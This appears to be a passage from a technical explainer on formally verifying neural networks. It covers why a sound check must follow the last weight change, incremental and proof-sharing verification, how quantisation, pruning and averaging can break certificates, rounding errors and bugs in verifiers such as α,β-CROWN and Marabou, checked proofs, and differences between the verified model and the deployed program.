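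Earlier work with formal guarantees used slow verifiers to find counterexamples during training. Yang and colleagues used fast attacks instead and added loss terms that encourage a large certified region. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the finished networks. This produced the first formally verified neural controllers that work from sensor readings instead of the full state for a pendulum and a two-dimensional quadrotor model.

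In this approach, lowering ρ can also address a failed verification without retraining. It makes the first condition easier to meet but shrinks the region. Yang and colleagues use binary search to find the largest ρ that the verifier can certify. ACAS Xu properties have no such adjustable parameter, so the only options after finding a counterexample are to change the network or the requirement.

Verifiers, as well as attacks, still guide the training of controllers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents both counterexample-guided training and certified training as ways to obtain a controller and a function V that a verifier can handle. The verifier can check the controller, the system's equations and V as a single function, and its bounds can also be part of the training loss.

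At the goal, V is zero before and after the step, so the margin there is exactly zero and the proof fails if the bounds are even slightly loose. The example therefore lets V(x′) exceed (1 − κ)·V(x) by up to 10⁻⁶, with κ = 0.1. As long as the system stays in the verified region, this guarantees only that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. The certificate shows that the system comes very close to the goal, but proving that it converges to the goal would require a separate argument for the region near it.

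## Why a sound check must follow the last weight change

Every repair loop described so far that ended with a guarantee ran a verifier on the finished network. DL2 did not, and a later check with ERAN showed that 33 of DL2's 36 ACAS Xu networks violated their specifications. The argument for a final sound check has four premises.

1. A specification covers every input in a set, and the set is usually infinite.
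2. Retraining enforces the condition at finitely many points.
3. An attack that finds nothing leaves the rest of the set unchecked.
4. A proof applies to one set of weights, so any later update voids it.

Therefore, only a "holds" verdict from a sound verifier on the final weights supports the claim that the network meets its specification. A network without this verdict may still meet its specification.

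A loop driven by a verifier meets this requirement automatically, because it stops when the verifier returns "holds" and the weights don't change afterwards. A loop driven by an attack stops when the attack finds no counterexample. The current weights have not yet had a sound check at that point, so the loop still needs a verifier run and has to resume if that run finds a counterexample.

The saved network may not be the one the verifier checked. Training programs often save the version with the best test accuracy instead of the last one, and a loop with a limit on rounds can end just after a retraining step, before the new weights are checked. Storing a checksum of the weight file with the certificate lets anyone confirm that the certificate was issued for those weights.

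### When finitely many points are enough

Checking the corners of the input set is enough to verify a linear regression model. Boetius and colleagues prove that this also works for single ReLU units and linear classifiers on a box, because their output only rises or only falls as one input increases and the others stay fixed. A box with five inputs has 2⁵ = 32 corners, so 32 evaluations verify such a model. These evaluations are a sound check and must use the final weights. Networks with hidden layers have no comparable list of points.

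Certified training also needs a sound check after the last weight update, even though a penalty of zero proves the specification on a whole region. A training step normally computes the penalty before it updates the weights, so the last recorded penalty applies to the previous weights. Computing the bound once more after the last update solves this.

### Stronger attacks

Even a strong attack can miss many counterexamples, so it cannot replace the verifier. The networks in SoundnessBench show this. Zhou and colleagues planted ten counterexamples in each of 26 small networks with between 10 and 75 inputs. One part of the training loss rewarded a wrong answer at each planted point, and the other part was adversarial training with PGD, which removed failures that were easy to find. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack and with 5,000-step PGD from 1,000 starting points. The attacks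 left 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples undiscovered.

In one convolutional network with 25 inputs, planted counterexamples were on average 0.00026 away from the nearest correctly classified point, in a box with a half-width of 0.5. A cube with a half-width of 0.00026 fills about 10⁻⁸² of that box. More random starts therefore don't help an attack find a counterexample unless the gradients happen to lead to it.

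These counterexamples were deliberate, created by a loss term that ordinary retraining lacks. But an attack-driven loop also trains the network until a particular attack finds nothing, which removes the failures that attack can find without training against the others. A clean result from the same attack is then weak evidence that no counterexamples remain. In the digit repairs by Boetius and colleagues, the verifier often found further counterexamples after PGD had stopped finding them, although nobody had planted any. A different attack makes a better test than the one used in training, but it still checks only the points it visits.

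### Random inputs

A statistical claim may be enough if inputs arrive at random from a known distribution, nobody chooses them to cause harm, and the application can tolerate rare failures. If a million random samples from that distribution produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3·10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. At that rate, ten million uses would still produce about 30 failures.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the application, but it differs from the specification, which allows no failures. It also requires new samples after the last weight change.

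### Dense sampling with a Lipschitz bound

A Lipschitz bound L turns samples into a proof by guaranteeing that

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ L·d,

where d is the largest difference between x and x′ in any single input. A sample with a positive value v then proves that s is non-negative everywhere within a distance of v/L.

The original spike network has a maximum slope of 2,000, and almost every sample returns 1. Each of these samples covers 1/2,000 = 0.0005 on either side, so covering the interval from 0 to 1 takes about 1,000 evenly spaced points. If the first point is at 0.0005 and the spacing is 0.001, the two points nearest the tip of the spike are 0.6995 and 0.7005. Both return exactly 0 and cover nothing beyond themselves. The proof correctly fails, because the network has counterexamples between these two points.

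The number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Five inputs with the same range, slope and sampled value require 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ points, which would take more than 11 days at a billion evaluations per second. Thirty inputs require 10⁹⁰ points.

The bound L also needs a proof. Someone who estimated it from slopes at sampled points could easily miss the spike, measure a slope of zero at every point and conclude that a single sample was enough. Adding up the sizes of the spike network's output weights gives a simple valid bound of 2,000 + 4,000 + 2,000 = 8,000. This is four times the true maximum slope and raises the number of samples needed to 4,000 in one dimension and about 10¹⁸ in five.

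Dense sampling with a proven Lipschitz constant L is sound, so it is a verifier. Both L and the sampled values depend on the weights, so a weight change invalidates this proof, as it does any other verifier's proof.

### Reusing an old proof

Verifying from scratch after every small update seems wasteful because the new network usually behaves much like the old one. IVAN, the tool presented in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), reuses the tree of splits from an earlier branch-and-bound run. It starts from the final pieces of the old tree, computes new bounds for each with the new weights, and splits a piece further if its bound is too loose.

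Reusing the old splits is sound because each one separates the inputs that make a unit's input negative from those that do not, so the pieces cover the whole set whatever the weights are. The bounds do not carry over, so IVAN recomputes all of them. In a small example, verification from scratch needed nine bound computations, starting from the old pieces needed five, and first removing an unhelpful split reduced this to three. On networks whose weights had been rounded to 16 or 8 bits, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu.

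The new bounds are necessary because old proofs rarely remain fully valid after the weights change. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) built proofs from combinations of unit states that rule out a counterexample, then rechecked each combination on a compressed network. Rounding the weights of ACAS Xu networks left only 17.4% of the proofs fully valid, although at least 90% of the combinations in every proof still held. Removing a fifth of the connections from digit classifiers did more damage, and in 16.7% of those proofs at most a fifth of the combinations still held. A combination that no longer holds leaves a gap in the proof that the verifier has to close, but it does not mean that the new network violates the specification.

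Some results provably carry over without a new check under certain conditions. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows that a verifier can keep the combinations it has found impossible when it moves to a smaller input set on the same network. The proof requires the network to be identical, so it does not apply between rounds of retraining.

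A verifier can also store a partial proof as a box of values at a middle layer. From any value in the box, the remaining layers produce an acceptable output. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) study these boxes, which they call templates, in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. If all the values that a new query produces at that layer lie inside the box, the verifier can skip the later layers. If retraining changes only the earlier layers, the box remains valid, and the verifier only has to prove that the new values stay inside it. A change to a later layer invalidates the box. Even valid templates can slow verification down, because making and comparing them takes time and many queries may not fit inside any of them.

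For changes to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues calculate how large an update the old proof can tolerate. When the satisfaction function is simply the network's output, the limit is

δ = (proven lower bound on s) / (greatest length of the vector entering the last layer).

The spike network with k = 400 has a proven lower bound of 0.6. Its three hidden outputs are at most 0.301, 0.3 and 0.299, so their vector has length at most 0.52. This makes δ about 1.15, so the specification still holds if the squares of the changes to the three output weights add up to no more than 1.15². For changes this small, the calculation proves that the old certificate covers the new weights, and the verifier does not need to run again.

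### Changes after verification

Engineers often alter a network after training to make it smaller, faster or more accurate. Quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, is a common example. A simple 8-bit scheme represents each weight as a whole number between −127 and 127 multiplied by a shared step size.

The certified spike network with k = 400 has output weights of −400, 800 and −400. The largest weight sets the rounding step at 800/127 ≈ 6.30. Each weight of −400 is exactly 63.5 steps from zero and rounds to −64 steps, or about −403.15. The three terms then no longer cancel to the right of the spike, and the output falls from 0.99 at x = 0.701 to −0.89 at x = 1. It is negative for every x above about 0.859, so rounding has created counterexamples in 14% of the input set, where the verified output was 1 throughout. The weight change has a length of about 4.45, well beyond the limit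 of 1.15.

A certificate for one number format does not cover another, even a more precise one. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, construct a small network that is robust with one or three bits after the binary point but not with two. All three formats store its weights exactly, so the failure comes entirely from rounding during the calculation. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) also reports verdicts that changed with the number of bits, and suggests that these properties were already close to failing.

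The direct solution is to verify the quantised network itself. Giacobbe and colleagues did this for a digit classifier with 890 units, and their solver needed up to 16 hours to find an attack. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues instead included the rounding in certified training and then verified the result (*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, 2022).

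Pruning removes weights or whole units that seem to contribute little. If pruning changes no score by more than τ anywhere in the input set, the gap between any two scores changes by at most 2τ, so a certificate with a margin of at least 2τ still holds for the pruned network. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) applies this in the opposite direction, by verifying a pruned network and transferring the guarantee to the larger original. In either direction, τ must be a proven bound over the whole input set, and the largest difference measured on a test sample is not enough.

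Averaging the weights of several networks can fail even if all of them are certified. Take the repaired spike network with k = 1000, and make a copy in which the second and third units have swapped places. Both networks compute exactly the same function and meet the specification. Averaging their weights and constants gives

f(x) = 1 − 1000·ReLU(x − 0.699) + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.7005),

which is negative for every x above 0.7 and stays at −0.5 from 0.7005 onwards. In practice people usually average versions from a single training run, which are much more alike, but the certificates for the individual versions still do not cover the average.

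Fine-tuning is more training, so it requires a new final sound check. Developers who expect regular small updates can prepare for them. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes a network in which each weight is an interval instead of a number. A proof for this network covers every choice of weights inside the intervals, so updates that stay within them need no new proof. Wider intervals allow larger updates but give looser bounds, so the proof may fail. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) similarly defines a property that must hold for every network that a limited number of flipped bits could produce. In both cases, the proof covers many possible sets of weights but does not apply to any others.

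### Final passes that end in "unknown"

If the final pass returns "unknown", the easiest response is to run the verifier again with more time or different settings. If a sound verifier returns "holds" on its twentieth attempt, the guarantee is as strong as it would have been on the first. Repeated sampling tests, by contrast, need a correction because each extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

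A verifier that splits the input set may also have proved the specification on most of it. Linear bounds did this for 99.8% of the input set of the half-repaired spike network. One option is to use the network only on the proved pieces and send all other inputs to a fallback system. Another is to retrain for a larger margin, which makes the specification easier to prove but also voids the partial proofs.

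### Passes that cover only some specifications

Many networks have to meet several specifications at once. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, for example, tried to repair one ACAS Xu network for properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 together. Suppose a team verifies property 1, retrains the network to repair property 2, and then verifies only property 2. Both properties have passed verification, but the certificate for property 1 applies only to the weights before retraining.

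The spike network's original output never exceeded 1, so it would have met a second specification that limited the output to 2. The smallest change to the output weights that removed the counterexample at x = 0.7 also raised the output at x = 1 to 302. The network then met the first specification but violated the second. The final pass therefore has to include every specification, even those that held before the repair.

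### Networks too large to verify

For some networks, no available verifier finishes on the specified input set. The developers can verify a smaller set, such as narrower boxes around selected inputs, and claim that the property holds for every input in it. For the remaining inputs, they can report which attacks they ran and the budget for each, or give a statistical limit on how often the property fails.

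Some conditions can be guaranteed without proving anything about the network. For property 2 of ACAS Xu, a line of code after the network could compare the five scores and, whenever "clear of conflict" had the highest, lower it to the highest of the other four. The combined program would then meet property 2 on every input, whatever weights retraining produced. This works because the program can tell from the scores alone whether the condition has failed. It does not work for the robustness of an image classifier, because the program does not know the correct class of a new image. It also leaves the network's underlying error in place, so the advice may still be poor in ways that the specification does not cover.

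### Stopping conditions and the claims they support

The table assumes that the verifier itself makes no errors. "Holds" refers to the verifier's model of the arithmetic.

| Last event before release | Strongest claim about the released network |
|---|---|
| Retraining ended at the round limit, with all listed counterexamples corrected | It passes at the listed points. |
| An attack found nothing on the final weights | It passes at every point the attack evaluated. |
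| N new random samples, drawn once after training, all passed | With confidence 1 − δ, it fails on at most ln(1/δ)/N of inputs from the same distribution. |
| The verifier returned "unknown" on the final weights | It meets the specification on any pieces that the verifier proved, and passes at the points tested elsewhere. |
| The verifier returned "holds" for some specifications | It meets those specifications on every input in their sets. The others have only the support of their tests. |
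| The verifier returned "holds" for all specifications, and the weights then changed | The old certificates support no claim. New tests support claims about the points they cover. |
| The verifier returned "holds" for all specifications, and the weights then changed within a proven tolerance | It meets every specification on every input in its set. |
| The verifier returned "holds" for all specifications on the final weights | It meets every specification on every input in its set. |

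## Rounding errors and bugs inside the verifier

A "holds" verdict on the final weights can be wrong, because verifiers compute with rounded numbers and are large programs that contain bugs. They sometimes return "holds" for a network that has counterexamples, or return an input as a counterexample when the network handles it correctly.

### Floating-point numbers

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, as a number with a fixed count of binary digits multiplied by a power of two. The 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits and the 64-bit format keeps 53. After each operation, the processor rounds the exact result to a number the format can hold.

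Just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 2 apart. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 2²⁴. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is therefore 0, while 64-bit arithmetic gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations also matters, because 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

The 64-bit format has the same problem with larger numbers. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, give the example 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰, which comes out as 0. Small numbers also need rounding, since decimals such as 0.1 have no exact binary form. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, point out that (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give different results.

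Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can change the verdict when the margin is close to zero. In exact arithmetic, the spike network with k = 1000 outputs exactly 0 at x = 0.7 and meets its specification. In 64-bit arithmetic, the output is about −8.9·10⁻¹⁶, which violates the specification. In 32-bit arithmetic, it is about +1.3·10⁻⁵, which passes. The results differ because neither format can store 0.699 or 0.7 exactly, and the gap between the two stored numbers is slightly more than 0.001 in 64-bit but slightly less in 32-bit.

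### Where verifiers round

Most verifiers reason about the real-valued model but calculate in floating-point arithmetic. α,β-CROWN, for example, uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

Bounds are valid only if rounding never makes them too narrow. Suppose a verifier computes an interval for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. With ordinary rounding, both limits are 0, so the interval excludes the true value of 1. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 then lies between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and subtracting 2²⁴ gives the interval [0, 2], which contains 1.

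Many verifiers leave out this step. Zombori and colleagues note that ReluVal, an interval-based verifier, does part of its calculation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and that nnenum's developers chose speed over reliable arithmetic.

A wrong bound can also remove part of the problem before the main search starts. MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier, bounds the input of every unit in a presolve step and replaces the unit's output with a constant zero if the upper bound is zero or less. If rounding wrongly pushes that bound to zero or below, the main search misses any counterexamples that switch the unit on.

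The solver makes further errors during the search because it uses floating-point arithmetic to decide whether to discard a region. It discards a region if the linear program for that region has no solution or if the lower bound is high enough. Tsao and Talbot tested Gurobi's accuracy on six equations with sines and cosines by comparing its solution with that of IBEX, a solver that returns small boxes guaranteed to contain a true solution. For three of the six variables, Gurobi's value lay outside the corresponding box. The discrepancies were smaller than 10⁻¹³, and Tsao and Talbot think the sines and cosines probably contributed to them. Errors of this size would affect a verdict only if the margin were extremely small.

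### False "holds" verdicts from rounding

Rounding can also make a verdict completely wrong. Zombori and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the order in which a program adds numbers. These networks had counterexamples when run normally, but the solver's calculations missed them. For the basic design, MIPVerify returned "holds" in every setting they tried, with Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK as its solver. The order of operations inside commercial solvers depends on heuristics that are often secret, so verifier developers can't easily control it.

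Ordinary retraining is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, because trained networks normally tolerate small changes to their weights. The main risk is that someone submits a network designed to pass certification despite its faults. Very small changes to the weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that other attacks are possible.

Tsao and Talbot found false verdicts on networks that nobody had designed to exploit rounding. They took nine cases with known answers from the competition benchmark that encodes logical formulas, and turned off the attacks that most verifiers run before attempting a proof. α,β-CROWN then returned "holds" for two networks that had counterexamples. It made one error on both the CPU and the GPU, and the other only on the CPU. PyRAT's GPU version returned "holds" for the same two networks.

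They attribute the problem to rounding, which is plausible for this benchmark. A counterexample must set every input to exactly 0 or 1, with no margin, so a tiny error in a bound can exclude it. However, the experiment does not rule out other bugs. PyRAT's CPU version rounds outwards and could have served as a comparison, but it timed out on both networks.

In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN had solved all 100 cases of this benchmark correctly, with its attacks and a mixed-integer solver turned on. An attack can hide a fault in the proof procedure by finding the counterexample first. But in the final pass of a retraining loop that begins each round with an attack, the attack finds no counterexamples, so the result depends entirely on the proof procedure.

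### False "holds" verdicts from bugs

Some verifier errors have nothing to do with arithmetic. To look for them, Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on the 206 SoundnessBench cases with planted counterexamples that strong attacks had missed. Because each case has a counterexample, any "holds" verdict is false. Three of the four verifiers gave false verdicts when allowed 100 seconds per case.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, which replaces small windows of an image with their average values. On one of these networks, both verifiers returned "holds" for all nine planted cases when they split on units. When they split on inputs instead, α,β-CROWN still returned six false verdicts and NeuralSAT three.

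The two verifiers failed together because both used auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds. The library handled pooling as if each window started where the previous one ended. The windows in these networks did not, so auto_LiRPA computed wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly returned "holds" for all ten planted cases on one network with the curved tanh function, and for 19 of the 20 on two vision transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in how Marabou worked with Gurobi but have not identified the exact cause. The 2024 version made no such errors, although it no longer supported vision transformers.

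PyRAT returned no false verdicts, and no verifier returned any on the fully connected ReLU networks or on the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling. This is limited evidence of soundness, because a verifier that times out also avoids false verdicts, and many of the cases were too hard to settle in 100 seconds. On the networks with two convolutional layers, for instance, α,β-CROWN proved at most a third of the cases that had no planted counterexample, and PyRAT proved an eighth.

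Marabou's problem with vision transformers had already affected the 2023 competition, where Marabou reported that the specification held in every case of a transformer benchmark. No other participant could find a counterexample in any of them. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

The 2026 competition used a transformer benchmark with the same weakness. Ladner and colleagues report that its designers removed the cases in which PGD found a counterexample with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's full marks on it therefore do not show that its 200 "holds" answers are correct.

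ACT also includes a test for this kind of bug, which runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values inside the network lie within their computed bounds. A value outside its bounds proves that the verifier has made an error. This test might have caught the pooling bug, but because it only checks samples, it cannot prove that the bounds are correct for every input.

### Wrong answers in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

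The table shows the number of wrong answers in the main track of each competition. The organisers scored the 2025 results twice. They first accepted only counterexamples that violated the specification when run, then also accepted those that missed a violation by up to 10⁻⁶. A dash means the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
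| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 0 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| Agate | – | – | 955 |

These figures include invalid and missing counterexamples as well as false "holds" verdicts, so they don't directly measure soundness. Agate's total, for example, comes largely from the bug that corrupted its counterexamples. In 2026, 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 penalties came from the sentence classification benchmark, and the published totals don't separate counterexample errors from false "holds" verdicts.

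When the organisers counted the 2025 results with the tolerance instead of without it, each tool gained exactly as many wrong answers as it lost correct "holds" answers. NeuralSAT's wrong answers, for instance, rose from 5 to 17, while its correct "holds" answers fell from 1,382 to 1,370. The additional errors were therefore "holds" verdicts that the organisers had accepted without the tolerance. Many of these verdicts may be correct in exact arithmetic, but the networks come so close to a violation that a change of 10⁻⁶ reverses the result.

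SoundnessBench was part of the main track in 2026, with 60 cases on two new networks. α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, answered 59 correctly and one incorrectly. Vibecheck solved 53 and made no errors. NeuralSAT solved 27 and made eight errors. CORA proved 14 specifications and was not penalized for finding no counterexamples.

The competition's organisers can miss false "holds" verdicts, because they reject one only if another tool submits a valid counterexample. A verifier with no recorded errors may therefore still be unsound. In future competitions, the organisers want to explore using the correct answers directly for benchmarks where they are known in advance.

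### Counterexamples that the network passes

A verifier can also make the opposite error and return an input on which the network meets the condition. One cause is the solver's tolerance. By default, Gurobi treats a variable as a whole number if it is within 10⁻⁵ of one. In the mixed-integer encoding, a is 0 when a unit is off, so the constraint v ≤ u·a forces the unit's output v to zero. If the upper bound u is 1,000 and the solver accepts a = 0.00001 as zero, v can be as high as 0.01. Later weights can multiply this error until the solver's version of the network violates a condition that the real network meets. Tighter bounds reduce the error because they lower u.

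Such an input can stall a retraining loop. Suppose the verifier returns a point where s is 0.00001, and the network also passes at every other point on the list. The penalty μ·max(0, −s) is then zero at every point, so retraining leaves the weights unchanged. The verifier checks the same network again and will probably return the same point. This can continue until the loop reaches its limit on rounds.

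To avoid this, the loop should run every counterexample through the network before adding it to the list. If the network passes, the verifier's answer should count as "unknown", because it doesn't show whether the specification holds. Training with a small margin also helps with near misses. With the margin of 10⁻⁴ that Boetius and colleagues used, a point with s = 0.00001 would still have changed the weights.

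The competition's rules for checking counterexamples changed in 2026 for a similar reason. Earlier rules allowed a small tolerance when comparing an input and its output with the specification. Ladner and colleagues explain that the tolerance changes the problem, because a specification that holds exactly may fail when its limits are slightly wider. One tool could then prove the original specification while another submitted a counterexample to the wider one, and both could count as correct.

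The 2026 rules prevent this by checking the input exactly, recomputing the output in a fixed program, and not letting a near miss within 10⁻⁴ overturn another tool's "holds" verdict.

The spike network with k = 1000 would be such a borderline case. With 32-bit numbers, its output at x = 0.7 is about 1.3·10⁻⁵ above zero. A tool would keep its points whether it submitted x = 0.7 as a counterexample or returned "holds".

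### Outward rounding and its cost

Outward rounding makes a verifier's bounds valid for the real-valued model, but it can be slow. PyRAT's CPU version repeatedly switches the processor between rounding up and rounding down. In the test by Tsao and Talbot, it settled only one of the nine cases within five minutes. The GPU version cannot use outward rounding because PyTorch, which it relies on, provides no control over rounding.

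Other verifiers round outwards when they compute bounds but pass the cases they cannot settle to a mixed-integer solver. This can lose the soundness guarantee, because the solver uses ordinary rounding.

Tsao and Talbot therefore developed JET, a solver that uses outward rounding on GPUs. It narrows the range of every value in the network, working forwards from the inputs and backwards from the violated condition. If the ranges still allow a violation, JET tests the midpoint of the input box and then splits the box in two. It returns "unknown" if any boxes are still undecided when their widths reach a set limit, which was 10⁻⁶ in the experiments.

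JET made no errors on the nine cases, but it settled only two, both violations, and timed out on the rest. It never returned "holds", so the test provides no direct evidence of how reliable its "holds" verdicts are.

Outward rounding also does not prevent programming errors. Even if auto_LiRPA had rounded outwards, its bounds for average pooling would still have been wrong, because it calculated them for the wrong windows.

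### Safe bounds from an inexact solver

A verifier can use a fast, inexact solver and still obtain a reliable lower bound. Suppose the linear program for a region is to minimise c·x subject to A·x ≥ b, where each variable has known limits. Choose any list y of non-negative multipliers, one for each constraint. Since y·(A·x − b) cannot be negative for an allowed x, subtracting it from c·x gives

c·x ≥ y·b + (c − Aᵀy)·x.

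The right-hand side is easy to minimise because each variable can take whichever of its limits gives the lower value. The result is a valid bound for any y, and a good choice of y makes it tight. The solver can therefore compute y in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and only the calculation of the bound needs outward rounding.

For example, the smallest x between 0 and 1 that satisfies 3x ≥ 1 is 1/3, and the ideal multiplier is also 1/3. If the solver returns 0.334 instead, the formula gives 0.334 − 0.002·x, which is at least 0.332. If it returns 0.333, the formula gives 0.333 + 0.001·x, which is at least 0.333. Both lower bounds are below 1/3, so they are correct despite the errors in the multiplier.

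The extra calculation takes little compute, but the verifier has to repeat it for every region it discards. This is difficult if a commercial solver does the splitting internally, because the verifier may not have access to the individual regions or their multipliers. The solver's presolve step can also introduce errors that the formula does not cover.

An exact solver avoids rounding by storing every number as a fraction. The numerators and denominators can grow very long, which usually makes exact solvers much slower than floating-point ones.

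### Checked proofs

A verifier can also produce a proof of its "holds" verdict, which a separate program called a proof checker then checks. If the proof is correct, so is the verdict, even if the verifier has bugs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that proving a mature verifier free of bugs would be close to infeasible, while a checker can be much simpler.

Marabou's proofs use the Farkas lemma, a theorem about systems of linear constraints. If such a system has no solution, there are multipliers that combine its constraints into an obvious contradiction. Take the spike network with k = 400 and the case in which the first unit is on and the other two are off. A counterexample would have to satisfy

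400·(x − 0.699) − 1 > 0 and 0.7 − x ≥ 0.

The first inequality means that the output is negative, and the second means that the second unit is off. Multiplying the second inequality by 400 and adding it to the first gives −0.6 > 0, which is impossible. The proof for this case only has to list the multipliers 1 and 400, and the checker repeats the addition.

A complete proof is a tree that follows the verifier's splits and ends each branch with a contradiction of this kind. The checker verifies every contradiction and confirms that the splits cover all cases. It needs no information about how the verifier found the multipliers or chose the splits.

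The checker must also be reliable. Marabou's original proof checker was part of Marabou itself. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that a checker should meet a higher standard than the verifier, ideally with a formal proof of its soundness. It recommends functional programming languages because they allow precise calculations and make such a proof possible. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports the first certified checker for neural network verification, which checks Marabou's proofs.

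Proofs take time and storage, partly because verifiers record many intermediate results that the proofs don't need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method for removing them. Its best version reduced the size of proofs by 37% to 82% on average and the time to check them by 30% to 88%.

Proof production is also limited to certain methods. Marabou's version supports several piecewise-linear functions. Existing tools could not produce proofs for verifiers that first replace the network with a smaller approximation, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). The paper proposes a two-part proof for these verifiers. One part proves the specification for the smaller network, and the other proves that the smaller network's possible outputs include all those of the original. The competition's organisers describe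 requiring proofs for "holds" verdicts as a longer-term goal.

A checked proof can still be about the wrong network. If the checker takes its equations from the verifier, it will not detect that the verifier has misread a pooling layer. To catch such errors, the checker has to derive the equations from the network file. Checking the proof also does not show whether the specification expresses what its author intended, or whether the deployed program behaves like the real-valued model.

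A retraining loop needs to produce and check a proof only on the final pass, however many rounds it takes, because earlier rounds produce counterexamples, which the loop can check by running the network.

### A second verifier

For verifiers that produce no proofs, the simplest safeguard is to run a different verifier on the final weights. This helps only if the two are unlikely to share the same errors. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have been a poor pair for the networks with average pooling, because both relied on the same faulty library. SuperSimple also uses auto_LiRPA, and several of the 2026 entrants use Gurobi.

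PyRAT is more independent of α,β-CROWN because it computes its bounds with its own methods. Both solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases in 2026 with a limit of 116 seconds per case, so checking a result on these networks with the second verifier takes at most a few minutes. On harder networks, the second verifier may not finish. For the vision transformers, α,β-CROWN returned "holds" in 123 cases and PyRAT in only 70, so PyRAT could not confirm at least 53 of α,β-CROWN's verdicts.

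If the second verifier returns a counterexample, running the network on it settles the disagreement. If it returns "unknown", that result neither contradicts nor supports the first verdict. Two "holds" verdicts make an error less likely, but unlike a checked proof, they do not show why the specification holds.

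## Differences between the verified model and the program that runs

Even a verifier without bugs or rounding errors can return "holds" for a network that violates the property when run. The proof assumes exact real arithmetic, but the program that runs rounds after almost every operation.

### Soundness for the model and for the program

Let f(x) be the satisfaction function in the real-valued model, and let R(x) be the set of values that the deployed program can produce for x. R(x) can contain several values because some programs add numbers in a different order from one run to the next. A verifier can be sound in two senses.

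- It is sound for the real-valued model if "holds" guarantees f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the input set.
- It is sound for the deployed program if "holds" guarantees that every value in R(x) is at least 0, for every x in the input set that the program can represent.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its guarantees hold for the real-valued model, and practically sound if they hold for the program that runs. Theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. Suppose a network computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and has to output at least 0.5. The exact result is 1, so the real-valued model meets the specification. A program that adds from left to right with 32-bit floating-point numbers outputs 0 and violates it. A verifier that calculated with exact fractions would correctly return "holds" for the model, even though the program fails.

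The program can also satisfy a property that the model violates. It has only finitely many inputs, so a violation that lies between them never occurs, and rounding can turn a slightly negative output into zero.

### Why the same network gives different outputs

The simplest cause of these differences is the number format. For example, the spike network at k = 1000 passes with 32-bit numbers but fails with 64-bit numbers.

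The order of addition also affects the result. The exact value of 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ is 2, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0 when the terms are added from left to right. If one processor adds the first two terms, another adds the last two, and the program then combines the halves, the result is 1.

Graphics processors split sums like this to save time, and whether they do can depend on the batch, the group of inputs that the program processes together. *CoRun* (2026) describes routines that divide each sum between processor units when the batch is too small to keep them all busy. The output for one input can therefore change slightly with the number of other inputs in the batch.

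A software update can also change a network's results. In tests of a language model, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found identical results with versions 12.8 and 12.9 of Nvidia's CUDA software, but different results with versions 11.8 and 12.0.

The network file does not determine which program will run. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, point out that ONNX, the format the verification competition uses to distribute its networks, does not prescribe an order of operations.

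### Interval bounds along one order

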